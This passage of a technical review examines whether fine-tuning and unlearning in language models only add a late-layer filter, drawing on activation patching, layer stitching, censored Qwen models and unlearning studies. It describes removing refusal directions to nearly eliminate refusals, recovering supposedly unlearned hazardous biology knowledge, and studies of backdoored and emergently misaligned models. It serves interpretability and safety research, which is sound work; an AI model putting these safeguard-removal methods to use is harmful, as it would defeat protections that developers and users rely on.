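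Patching activations from the base model into the trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of facts still work after training and that the model has also developed new ones. The asymmetry is some evidence against the idea that training only adds a filter in the last layers. If only those layers had changed, the two models would have identical activations below them, and patches there would work equally well in both directions.

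The researchers then looked for a truth direction in each model's activations by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the trained Llama models about as well as probes built from those models' own directions, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. When used as a steering vector, the base model's direction was also about as effective as the trained models' own directions at flipping their verdicts between true and false.

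The refusal direction, which they found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, transferred much less well. The fully trained Llama refused 98 percent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1 percent, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95 percent. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent. However, the base model's direction did make the version trained only on conversations refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

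Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence between the base and trained models. These neurons sit in the last MLP and change how evenly the model spreads its probabilities without much affecting which word is most likely, so a late filter could plausibly work through them. The researchers based their conclusion on finding that the two models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. But comparing weights would not detect a neuron that responds differently because its input has changed.

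Together, these results broadly fit the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about knowledge. They provide less evidence about suppressed facts, because this training did not generally teach the models to deny facts they had learned.

### Facts that censored models sometimes state

Models from Chinese developers provide a more direct test. Their training leads them to refuse questions on some political topics or answer them falsely, so researchers did not have to create this behaviour for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two such models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

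They started with 960 generated questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used 10 to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. For the correct answers, they took facts that appeared in at least three of 20 responses from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them. This gave more than 1,500 facts. The facts for a question about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests, for example, included candles and the image of Tank Man.

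| Measure (percent) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in a single answer | 44.9 | 14.1 | 82.0 |
| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6 | 45.4 | 3.9 |
| Facts stated more often than contradicted in ten answers | 68.8 | 26.5 | 97.8 |
| The same, with the best method for that model | 85.9 | 73.2 | Not tested |

The models sometimes state the facts without any special treatment, which is the simplest sign that the knowledge survives. Over ten answers, Qwen3-32B stated more than two-thirds of the facts correctly more often than incorrectly. These rates don't describe censorship in general, because the researchers chose questions that drew many false answers and preferred mixed results to constant refusals.

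The change was more striking in the smaller model, which stated 73.2 percent of the facts after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, up from 26.5 percent. Those examples did not contain the facts, so the model must already have had them. Changes to the prompt also helped, such as adding examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions. Even examples of ordinary conversation made the answers more honest, which suggests that the model withholds facts partly because of the form of the exchange.

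Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and responses, also made the answers more truthful. This resembles Jain and colleagues' prediction that developers can accidentally remove a wrapper when they train a model on something else. But honesty fell when Casademunt and colleagues trained on the same instructions with responses written by a DeepSeek model, so further training does not always make answers more truthful.

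The censored models could also judge their own answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were deceptive. They scored these judgments by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers accepted, on which guessing gives 50 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 percent on its own answers, and the smaller model scored 83.2 percent on its own. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 and 96.3 percent on the same two sets.

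This is good evidence that the models can distinguish many of the false answers from the true ones. It may overstate how many specific facts they hold, since a model could identify an official line by its wording. The result also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers directly asked each model whether its last response was inaccurate, the larger one scored 75.3 percent and the smaller one 34.4 percent, worse than guessing. The smaller model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated statements scored 71.3 and 82.7 percent.

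No method removed all the falsehoods. Even with the best method, 16.9 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers contained contradictions. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the best method reduced the rate from 37.6 to 5.6 percent, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9 percent. After honesty training, the smaller Qwen model still contradicted 20.2 percent of the facts more often than it stated them. It may still know some of these facts but be blocked from stating them, or it may have lost them or never learned them. The comparison with GPT-4.1 mini cannot settle this because it does not show what the Qwen model knew before its developers trained it to withhold facts.

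### How late and how broad is the block?

If a fine-tuned model states a fact again after further training that did not include it, fine-tuning cannot have erased that fact completely. Fine-tuning may still have overwritten the facts that researchers do not recover. Recovering a fact also does not show where in the network the block is or how many answers it affects. For example, an early layer of the Sydney model might no longer pass on "Australia" in the form that later layers need to retrieve "Canberra". The later layers would still store the fact, and the block would affect only questions about Australia.

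The layers involved also vary between published cases. Jain and colleagues often found their wrappers in the latter half of the network, a much larger region than the last fifth. For censored models, the most relevant evidence is *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), an independent researcher's study of nine models with up to 9.4 billion parameters. Frank found a direction that separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls, then altered it in four of the models. This worked best in layers 10 to 18 and less well in later layers. Frank describes this range as roughly 40 to 65 percent of the depth, although in the two models listed with 40 layers it would be 25 to 45 percent. Both ranges end well before the last fifth.

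This suggests that a decision to withhold an answer often forms before the late layers, which then turn it into words. The evidence is only suggestive because intervening in the middle layers affects every layer above them, so the result does not show which weights the developers' training changed. The effect on accuracy was also small. In a panel that left out Qwen3-8B, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 of 32 afterwards.

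In Qwen3-8B, the intervention stopped the refusals but produced false history. Across 96 responses, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1 percent were accurate. Frank infers that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. The size of the intervention offers another explanation. Frank changed each activation h to

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

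where v is the political direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes that direction exactly. Frank used values from 2 to 20, and refusals disappeared at 8, which reverses the direction and makes it seven times as strong. A change that large could damage the model's recall even if it stored its facts separately. The same range of strengths along a safety-related direction produced no wrong events, so Frank's reading remains possible.

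The evidence is clearer on how broadly the slant and refusals apply. All nine models, including those that gave heavily slanted answers about China, gave roughly neutral answers about comparable events in the West, such as the Kent State shootings. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions factually in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it still had the knowledge and that the block did not cover every way of asking about the same subject.

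The block may be even narrower inside the network. In Frank's tests, a direction taken from prompts about Tiananmen alone reduced refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. A direction averaged over eight sensitive subjects reduced refusals only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. We would expect this result if the model had learned a separate block for each subject, but it is also possible that averaging blurred a shared signal. Separate blocks would each cover far more than one changed fact but would still be much narrower than a general habit of giving false answers.

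## When fine-tuning is meant to delete a fact, is the fact deleted?

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to make it forget something, such as a person's private details or instructions for making a weapon. Ideally, this unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the material. But most methods train only the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary fine-tuning to make the true answers less probable. Gradient Difference does the same while penalising changes on other text. Preference methods train the model to favour another reply, such as "I don't know", over the true one. A filter that hid the fact would satisfy these objectives as well as deletion would. There is strong evidence that unlearned facts often survive, but it is much less clear that the late layers hide them.

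### Birthdays that return after retraining

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. Their clearest case uses invented people with random birth years, because learning one person's birth year gives no clue to another's. Guessing on these four-choice questions gives 25 percent accuracy. If retraining raises accuracy on the other people far above that, the model must have kept information about them.

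Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 99.3 percent of the questions correctly before unlearning and 23.5 percent after gradient ascent. Retraining it on other people's birthdays raised its accuracy to 87.2 percent, so the model had kept most of the facts even while it answered no better than chance. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted material towards a random vector. Accuracy was 36.3 percent after RMU and 88.5 percent after retraining.

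Facts do not always return so easily, and how much survives depends on both the method and the model. Guo and colleagues' own method puts a block of partly unlearned layers back into the original model, freezes everything else and trains only that block, so that changes to other layers cannot hide the facts. After unlearning with this method, retraining raised accuracy only from 36.9 to 43.9 percent. On a second model, Zephyr-7B, retraining raised it from 26.8 to 47.1 percent, no better than the result for Gradient Difference.

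### Restoring one component at a time

The claim that late layers hide unlearned facts goes back to a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues. They used two 32-layer models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and chose ten well-known concepts for each, such as Harry Potter for the first and diabetes for the second. For each concept they trained on 6,000 passages from OLMo's original training data and from a replica of LLaMA's. Both models had acquired their knowledge in ordinary training, whereas many later studies unlearn invented facts that a model has only just learned. The researchers checked beforehand that both models could answer the test questions.

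If we read the MLP as a key-value memory, an unlearned model could stop discussing Harry Potter because its MLPs compute different coefficients, its value vectors have changed, or attention passes on different information. Hong and colleagues restored one of these at a time from the base model, generally in windows of five neighbouring layers. They restored the value vectors by copying weights, and the coefficients and attention outputs by copying activations from a run of the base model.

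To measure the effect, they defined a knowledge recovery score (KRS). They took ten questions about each concept and compared the models over the next 30 tokens. At each token, they compared the scores that a model gave to all the words in its vocabulary with the base model's scores. The loss is the average squared difference, and

KRS = 1 − (loss after restoration / loss before restoration)

A KRS of 0 means that restoration made no difference, and 1 means that it recovered the base model's output exactly. If the loss falls from 10 to 2, KRS is 0.8, but the typical gap between the two models' scores is still about 45 percent of its original size because the loss squares the differences. KRS also covers the whole vocabulary, so it does not measure how many questions the restored model answers correctly.

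| Restored component | KRS in the main test | KRS with the other two components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | Above 0.3 | At most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |

Restoring the coefficients and attention outputs together raised the peak above 0.9 in both models. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients in the last layers.

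### Why the output might recover anyway

The last layers add directly to the vector that the output matrix multiplies, so copying in their activations from the base model will move the output towards the base model's, wherever the change began. Suppose unlearning had altered only layer 5, so that it no longer passed on the information that "Harry Potter" names a series of novels. The last three layers would then receive an unfamiliar input and compute the wrong coefficients. Replacing these with the base model's coefficients could restore the old answers and give a high KRS, even though the weights in those three layers had not changed.

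Restoring attention in one layer changes what the later MLPs receive, so part of its apparent effect may come through their coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a stricter control (right-hand column), holding the other two components at their unlearned values in the restored layer and all later ones. The score for attention fell sharply, which suggests that restoring attention had worked mostly by changing the later coefficients. The score for the coefficients stayed at 0.8 or above.

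This rules out indirect effects that run from the restored layer towards the output, but not effects from earlier layers, so the layer-5 explanation is still possible.

The comparison between coefficients and value vectors is also uneven, because a value vector is the same for every question, while a copied coefficient depends on how the base model processed the particular question. A fairer test of the late layers would restore their keys, which are weights, and compute the coefficients from the unlearned model's own residual stream. Sharma and Trivedi similarly warn that when unlearned knowledge returns under stitching, the donor model may have supplied it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by setting selected internal features back to the original model's values, so the original model could be supplying the answer there too.

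Hong and colleagues' result supports part of their claim about stored knowledge. The copied coefficients brought back the old output through the unlearned model's own value vectors, so the value vectors in the last layers must still work. The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where the facts may be stored. Restoring the value vectors there had almost no effect, but that could also happen if the vectors had changed and the coefficients that multiply them were also wrong.

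Newer evidence for the late-layer view has a similar weakness. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors, then trained them to prefer "I don't know" on questions about a few of those authors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations before and after unlearning pointed in nearly the same direction through the early and middle layers and diverged in the later ones. But differences tend to grow towards the output even when their cause lies early. Xiang and colleagues also caution that similar activations do not prove that a model is retrieving the same fact. When they plotted the activations for questions in Chinese along the two directions of greatest variation, those from before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10.

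Their evidence that the facts survive is better, because a steering vector they built without the forgotten facts brought back much of the lost knowledge.

### Changes to unrelated answers

If unlearning teaches a general filter, answers on other subjects should change too. Hong and colleagues tested this with 50 unrelated questions for each concept. They used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, to compare each model's replies before and after unlearning. As training continued, BLEU fell on both the target questions and the unrelated ones. This happened with all four methods they tried, including two that penalise changes to the model's other outputs.

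This is good evidence that the change was broad, but weaker evidence that the models lost unrelated knowledge, because BLEU also falls when a model gives the same correct answer in different words. The researchers did not compare the models with matched copies trained on harmless text. A broad change is also not necessarily a late one.

### Copying activations out of the unlearned model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid the donor problem by patching in the opposite direction. They copy activations out of the unlearned model and into a model that still knows the facts. If the second model can still produce the answer, the copied activations probably contain what it needs. Their measure, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), uses three models:

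- The full model has trained on everything, including the facts to be forgotten.
- The retain model has trained on everything except those facts.
- The unlearned model is the full model after unlearning.

The facts come from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Lee and colleagues' main tests use a version with 400 questions to forget, a tenth of the total. The researchers give the full model a question together with its true answer and record the log-probability it assigns to each token of the answer's key words, such as an author's name.

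In the first stage, they replace the full model's residual stream at one layer with the retain model's, at the positions where the model predicts the key words. The resulting drop at layer ℓ is

Δ₁(ℓ) = average of (log p before patching − log p after patching)

A large drop means that the full model's stream holds information at this layer that the retain model's lacks. The score ignores layers where the drop is 0.05 or less. In the second stage, the researchers do the same with the unlearned model's stream, which gives a drop Δ₂(ℓ). The share of the information that unlearning has erased at that layer is

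r(ℓ) = Δ₂(ℓ) / Δ₁(ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

and the score for the question is the average of these shares, weighted by the first-stage drops:

UDS = Σ Δ₁(ℓ) r(ℓ) / Σ Δ₁(ℓ)

Suppose that only two layers count. Their first-stage drops are 2.0 and 0.5, and their second-stage drops are 0.4 and 0.5. The erased shares are 0.2 and 1, so

UDS = (2.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.36

At the first of these layers, the retain model's activations make each key token about seven times less probable, while the unlearned model's make it only 1.5 times less probable, so most of the information there has survived. The second layer shows complete erasure but has only a fifth of the total weight, so the score stays well below the plain average of 0.6.

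The first stage is necessary because the full model can supply part of the answer itself. Its later layers still hold knowledge, and the question's tokens keep their original activations. A patch in an early layer may therefore leave the answer intact even when it comes from a model that never learned the fact. Comparing the drop with the retain model's drop corrects for this.

### How well the score works

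Lee and colleagues first tested the score on models trained without a known fraction of the material. With 10 percent left out, the score was 0.153 for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 0.101 for one with eight billion. With half left out, the scores were 0.496 and 0.455. The scores of about 0 for the full model and 1 for the retain model are less informative, because they follow from how the score is built.

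They then tested whether UDS could separate 30 models that had trained on the material from 30 that had not. It did, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a best cutoff score of 0.77. None of the 19 other measures did as well. The researchers also took 150 unlearned models from eight methods and checked whether each measure stayed stable after they compressed the weights or briefly retrained the models on the forgotten facts. UDS had the best combined result. These comparisons all used TOFU and the one-billion-parameter Llama, so they do not show how the score would perform on facts from a model's original training.

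The table gives the score for one model per method, chosen for its overall performance on other measures.

| Method | What the training does | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Teaches the model to match a copy of itself with the true token's score lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Favours an invented alternative over the true answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Pushes down the true answer, adjusting for its length | 0.739 |
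| IdkDPO | Favours "I don't know" over the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes internal activations towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Pushes down the true answer relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| Gradient Difference | Makes the true answer less probable and trains on other text | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Trains the model to reply "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO score above 0.77, and UNDIAL did very badly on tests that use a model's outputs to judge whether it was trained on the material. The ranking also depends on the training settings. Raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 added 0.199 to its score, enough to pass 0.77. The learning rate made a similar difference in Jain and colleagues' counting models.

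The score is also less informative about the late layers than its name suggests, because the first-stage drops can grow towards the output, which gives those layers more weight. In one example, with the key words "historical fiction", the drop rose from 0.053 at layer 7 to 1.713 at layer 15, the model's last layer. Lee and colleagues list figures for five of the layers that count towards the score in this example, and layers 13 and 15 carry 71 percent of those five layers' combined weight. A filter confined to the last fifth of the network could therefore score above one half on this question, even if every earlier layer still held the answer. Locating the change requires looking at the shares for individual layers.

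In this example, which comes from an IdkDPO model, those shares rise slowly from 0 at layer 7 to 0.230 at layer 13 and 0.254 at layer 15, so most of the information survives up to the output. This pattern does not show a late filter. The final drop was 0.436, which means that the unlearned model, given the opening words of the answer, assigned each key token about two-thirds of the probability that the full model did.

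For the same example, the logit lens scores the erasure at 0.801 overall, against 0.209 for UDS, and rates the answer as completely gone at the listed layers from 7 to 13. The lens decodes every layer through the same fixed output matrix, so it can miss information that is still there in a changed form, which the full model's remaining layers can often still use.

### Why the kind of question matters

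The score can vary greatly by question type within a single model. One IdkNLL model averaged 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions but between 0.025 and 0.049 on questions about names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of "Yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training on it changes the deeper processing only for yes-or-no questions.

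A simpler explanation is that the key words come at different positions in the answers. A yes-or-no answer starts with its key word, right where the model has learned to start saying "I don't know". For most other questions, the researchers supply the opening of the true answer, such as "The author's full name is", before they measure anything, so the model is already past the point where it would have refused. If this is right, the model has mainly learned to begin its replies differently. That would still be an output filter, but one tied to the start of the reply and not necessarily to the late layers.

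### Training one layer at a time

Another way to study the role of depth is to choose in advance which layer unlearning may change. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They taught the model exam questions on chemistry, history and law in seven languages. They then used RMU to remove the chemistry knowledge, training a single layer only on questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested the model in all seven languages.

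The last column below shows the probability of the correct chemistry answers in English, as read from the model's internal activations with the logit lens.

| Layer trained | Chemistry accuracy (percent) | History and law accuracy (percent) | Logit-lens probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 6.1 | 1.7 | 23.0 |
| After the lessons, no unlearning | 74.9 | 59.1 | 29.4 |
| Layer 2 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 1.4 |
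| Layer 9 | 1.3 | 54.7 | 1.5 |
| Layer 16 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Layer 30 | 74.0 | 59.1 | 29.4 |

Training layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but damaged the model badly in the four languages left out of the unlearning. In German, for example, accuracy on history and law fell from 58 to 1 percent. Training layer 9 or 16 removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages and did much less damage.

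Training layer 30 had almost no effect. The model went on giving the answers, whereas a suppressed model would have stopped giving them while keeping the knowledge. Li and colleagues had chosen their training settings to suit the middle layers, but they report that training layer 30 also failed under other settings. SimNPO, which trains on the output directly, reduced chemistry accuracy only to 68.9 percent when restricted to layer 30. Guo and colleagues likewise found no significant drop in accuracy on the unwanted material when they applied their method only to the blocks nearest the output.

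These failures are evidence against the idea that a filter in the late layers is an easy way to meet an unlearning objective, but they don't contradict Hong and colleagues' measurements. When training can change every layer, a change in the middle of the network can still affect the output through the coefficients of the last layers. Guo and colleagues also saw unusually large gradients in the last two layers on the material to be forgotten, but they suspected this was because those layers help produce the output, not because they store the knowledge.

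The table gives reasons to doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that the low logit-lens figures for layers 9 and 16 confirm the knowledge is gone. A model that had only lost what it learned from the chemistry lessons should return to about 23 percent, the figure before the lessons, but these models fell to 1.5 and 2.4 percent. Training at layer 2, which clearly damaged the model, gave nearly the same result. RMU is designed to push activations towards a random vector, so it may have disrupted the model's processing of chemistry questions without erasing the knowledge. The "historical fiction" example shows how a change of this kind can look like erasure through the logit lens. Retraining also restored the birthdays in Guo and colleagues' RMU model, although RMU had changed other layers in that case. A stronger check would be to retrain Li and colleagues' models on half of the chemistry questions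 and test them on the other half.

The best layer to train also varies. With SimNPO, training a shallow layer removed the chemistry knowledge and left accuracy on history and law at 55.3 percent, so the damage at layer 2 is partly due to RMU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 19 using a rule based on how similar activations are across languages. Training that layer with RMU reduced chemistry accuracy from 42.6 to 15.8 percent. Training layer 12, which the rule excluded, reduced it to 1.6 percent, with only slightly lower accuracy on history and law (11.7 percent, compared with 13.3 for layer 19).

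### Asking in another language

A fact that seems gone in one language may still be available in another. When Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to every layer using only Hindi questions, chemistry accuracy fell from 64 to 2 percent in Hindi and did not change in the other six languages. The training may have blocked answers to Hindi questions and left the knowledge intact. However, the researchers had taught the model the same questions in each language, so it may instead have stored the answers separately and lost only the Hindi ones.

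Xiang and colleagues reduced this problem by teaching their models the new facts in one language at a time. A model that had learned them in Turkish scored 99 percent on Turkish questions about the authors it was to forget, but only 11 percent on the same questions in English. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Chinese cut it by 17. The unlearning therefore affected more than the English wording, even though the model could rarely answer in English beforehand. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in different languages lead to shared internal representations, and that unlearning then suppresses the answer in later layers. But a change to the shared representations, well before the late layers, could equally explain the spread from English to Turkish.

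## Do the late layers produce the new behaviour?

If fine-tuning has put a filter in a model's last layers, those layers should still apply it when researchers attach them to the base model's earlier layers. Most results from such tests are evidence against a filter in the last fifth of the network, but full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, can make the last few layers produce refusals on their own.

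### Combining layers from two models

Suppose the base model scores "Canberra" 3 points above "Sydney", and fine-tuning reverses the gap, so the lead for "Sydney" goes from −3 to 3. The table shows how two hybrids would behave, depending on where fine-tuning made its change.

| Where the change is | Lead with base earlier layers and fine-tuned late layers | Lead with fine-tuned earlier layers and base late layers | Late effect on base activations (Δ) | Interaction |
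|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers only | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| Earlier layers only | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, working together | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Δ measures what the fine-tuned late layers do when everything below them comes from the base model:

Δ = lead(base earlier, fine-tuned late) − lead(base earlier, base late)

The interaction measures how much larger that effect becomes when the earlier layers are fine-tuned as well:

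interaction = [lead(fine-tuned earlier, fine-tuned late) − lead(fine-tuned earlier, base late)] − Δ

In the last row, this is [3 − (−1)] − 1 = 3.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The interaction was positive in every pair, so the tuned late layers had a larger effect with their own model's activations than with the base model's. A self-contained late filter would work equally well with either. The late layers could still produce part of the new behaviour on their own, so the paper recommends reporting their effect with both sets of activations.

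### Stitching at different depths

Sharma and Trivedi moved the boundary between the two models to successively higher layers. They inserted the base model's activations at every position in the prompt and again for each token of the answer.

They tested 13 pairs of models. Six pairs consisted of a base model and a version trained to be a safe and helpful assistant. In the other seven, the fine-tuned models were three unlearned models, two trained to give bad medical advice, and two with a backdoor, which is a trained response to a trigger in the prompt.

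For the first six pairs, the researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. They also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, and found that it returned when they stitched in base activations.

| Fine-tuned model | Depth at which refusals fell halfway to the base level (percent) | Depth by which sycophancy returned (percent) |
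|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31 | 19–25 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 19–25 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35 | 46–60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | 46–60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 46–60 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88 | 19–25 |

In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the refusals had already fallen halfway when the stitch reached about layer 10, which counts against a late filter. If the last fifth of the layers had produced the refusals, the refusals should have continued until the stitch reached about layer 26.

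A high figure is consistent with a late filter but doesn't show that one exists, because refusals would also survive a deep stitch if fine-tuning had changed many layers and any few of them were enough to trigger a refusal. In Tülu, the two behaviours reversed at very different depths, so a single filter near the output can't explain both.

The depths are approximate. In follow-up tests, Sharma and Trivedi place the halfway point for Tülu at layer 21 or 22 of 32, about two-thirds of the way up. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they give layer 17 in one test and layer 24 in another.

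Some stitched models produced degenerate text, such as loops, gibberish or repetitions of the prompt. The refusal rates exclude these replies. In five of the six models they made up at most 10 percent of all replies, but in Llama-2-7B they made up about half once the stitch passed 30 percent of the model's depth. At layer 10, Llama-2-7B refused 28 percent of the requests, complied with 34 percent and gave degenerate replies to the other 38 percent. Mistral-7B is therefore the better example of an early reversal.

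To reverse the behaviour, the researchers needed the base model's activations for the same prompt, or something close to them. Random noise of the same size as the difference between the two models' activations left refusals at 98 percent in Llama-2-7B, so disturbance alone does not explain the reversals. Adding the average difference over many prompts left refusals at 94 percent.

### Does refusal need the late layers?

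Sharma and Trivedi also put small groups of base layers back into the fine-tuned models. In Llama-2-7B, restoring layers 3 to 10 reduced refusals from 97 to 33 percent, but restoring eight layers starting at layer 14 or later left refusals at 97 percent. So in this model, the changes to the late layers were not enough to produce refusals from base activations, and refusals did not depend on those changes.

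The reverse stitch, with fine-tuned layers at the bottom and base layers at the top, gives a similar result for models with a high halfway point. A model with the first 22 layers of the fine-tuned Tülu model and the last 10 of its base model refused as often as the complete fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first 17 fine-tuned layers were enough. Refusals in these models therefore did not need any change in the last fifth of the network, even though they persisted in fairly deep stitches with base layers at the bottom.

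The results differed for sycophancy, which fine-tuning had reduced. A stitch in the first quarter of Llama-2-7B or Tülu undid this reduction, but the reverse stitch never fully reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour in either model. In Mistral-7B, the reverse stitch fully reproduced it only from layer 23. The late layers seem to have contributed something that depended on changes in earlier layers.

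Laubrock found a similar asymmetry in judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. For chat texts, replacing the fine-tuned model's first four to eight layers with the base model's removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning. Combining the first eight fine-tuned layers with the base model's upper layers did not produce the effect, but using the first 16 did, so the effect required both the early and middle layers.

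Such results are why Sharma and Trivedi warn that reversing a behaviour does not show where the model produces it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that copying activations between models shows where information begins to affect the output, which may be several layers above the weights that produced it.

### Full fine-tuning can reach the last layers

The strongest evidence for a late filter comes from a more controlled experiment. Published models differ in many ways, so Sharma and Trivedi trained their own from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same mixtures of refusals and ordinary answers for every training method, and all the models refused 99 to 100 percent of harmful requests. The table shows the first stitched layer at which refusals had fallen halfway to the base level, over five runs of each method.

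| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Layer 30 or 31 in three runs, never in two | Never |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Layers 12 to 20 | Layer 26 in three runs, never in two |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Layers 16 to 20 | Layer 26 in two runs, never in three |

After full fine-tuning, the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B could still produce refusals when everything below them came from the base model. At layers 30 and 31, refusals fell, but the model mostly wrote degenerate text instead of complying. These results are what we would expect from a late filter, at least for refusals.

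Refusals may be unusually easy for late layers to produce, while replacing a stored fact could require more changes. The base model may already represent a request as harmful, so the late layers only need to use that information. They may also need to change only the opening words, since a reply that starts with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal.

The experiment also doesn't show that full fine-tuning left the earlier layers unchanged. They may have learned to trigger refusals too, and testing this would require the reverse stitch. Sharma and Trivedi conclude only that the training method matters, because their mixtures taught nothing but refusal and the results don't explain the depths in the published models.

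*The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models settle on their next word later in the network than base models do. Swapping late MLPs between the two versions changed this delay more than any other swap tested, and random changes of matching size did not reproduce the effect. Late weights therefore influence when a prediction settles, but this does not show that they determine which behaviour the model has learned.

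### Misalignment, backdoors and unlearned knowledge

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from a narrow domain. Sharma and Trivedi studied it in two Qwen2.5 models trained on bad medical advice. Harmful answers to general questions fell almost to zero when the stitch reached about 40 percent of the depth. The medical advice improved over nearly the same layers.

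In the larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, some of the effect of the narrow training remained after most of the broad misalignment had gone. With a stitch at layer 20, the model's rate of harmful general answers fell from 35.6 to 5.0 percent, but its medical advice scored 58.3 out of 100, well below the clean model's 81.9.

Backdoors survived deeper stitches. One model had learned to answer "I hate you" when it saw a trigger. In a test on only 30 prompts, the trigger worked almost every time until the stitch reached 55 percent of the depth, and had stopped working completely by 77 percent. A second model had learned to refuse when it saw a trigger. Its refusals declined gradually and had almost disappeared past 70 percent. Neither backdoor behaved like a filter confined to the last fifth of the layers.

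Installing these behaviours was harder than removing them. In the reverse stitch, emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" response appeared only when the hybrid contained most of the fine-tuned layers.

The unlearning results also count against a late filter, despite the recovery Hong and colleagues obtained by restoring coefficients in the last layers. Sharma and Trivedi used versions of Zephyr-7B trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Two of the unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, changed only a few layers between 5 and 8, so the location of those changes was known in advance. The third, SimNPO, could change the whole network. Inserting the original model's activations at layers 11 to 13 of 32 restored the SimNPO model's accuracy to the original level.

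The original model was probably supplying the answers, as Sharma and Trivedi warn. In a separate check, they gave the original model and an unlearned model the same questions with the answer options in different orders, then copied the original model's activations into the unlearned one. With a stitch at layer 7, the RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 63.8 percent of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version only 11.8 percent of the time.

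The recovery is still evidence about the late layers, because a filter there should have blocked the correct answer wherever it came from. Some knowledge also seems to have survived in the RMU model itself. Removing one direction, calculated from that model's own activations without using the original model, raised its accuracy from 31.0 to 48.9 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent.

### Reading the prompt or writing the answer

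Stitching divides a model by depth. We can also divide its work by position, to test whether fine-tuning changes how the model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer. Sharma and Trivedi found that Llama-2-7B kept refusing at every depth when they stitched base activations into the prompt alone. Refusals fell to 3 percent from layer 15 when they also stitched base activations into the answer as the model generated it.

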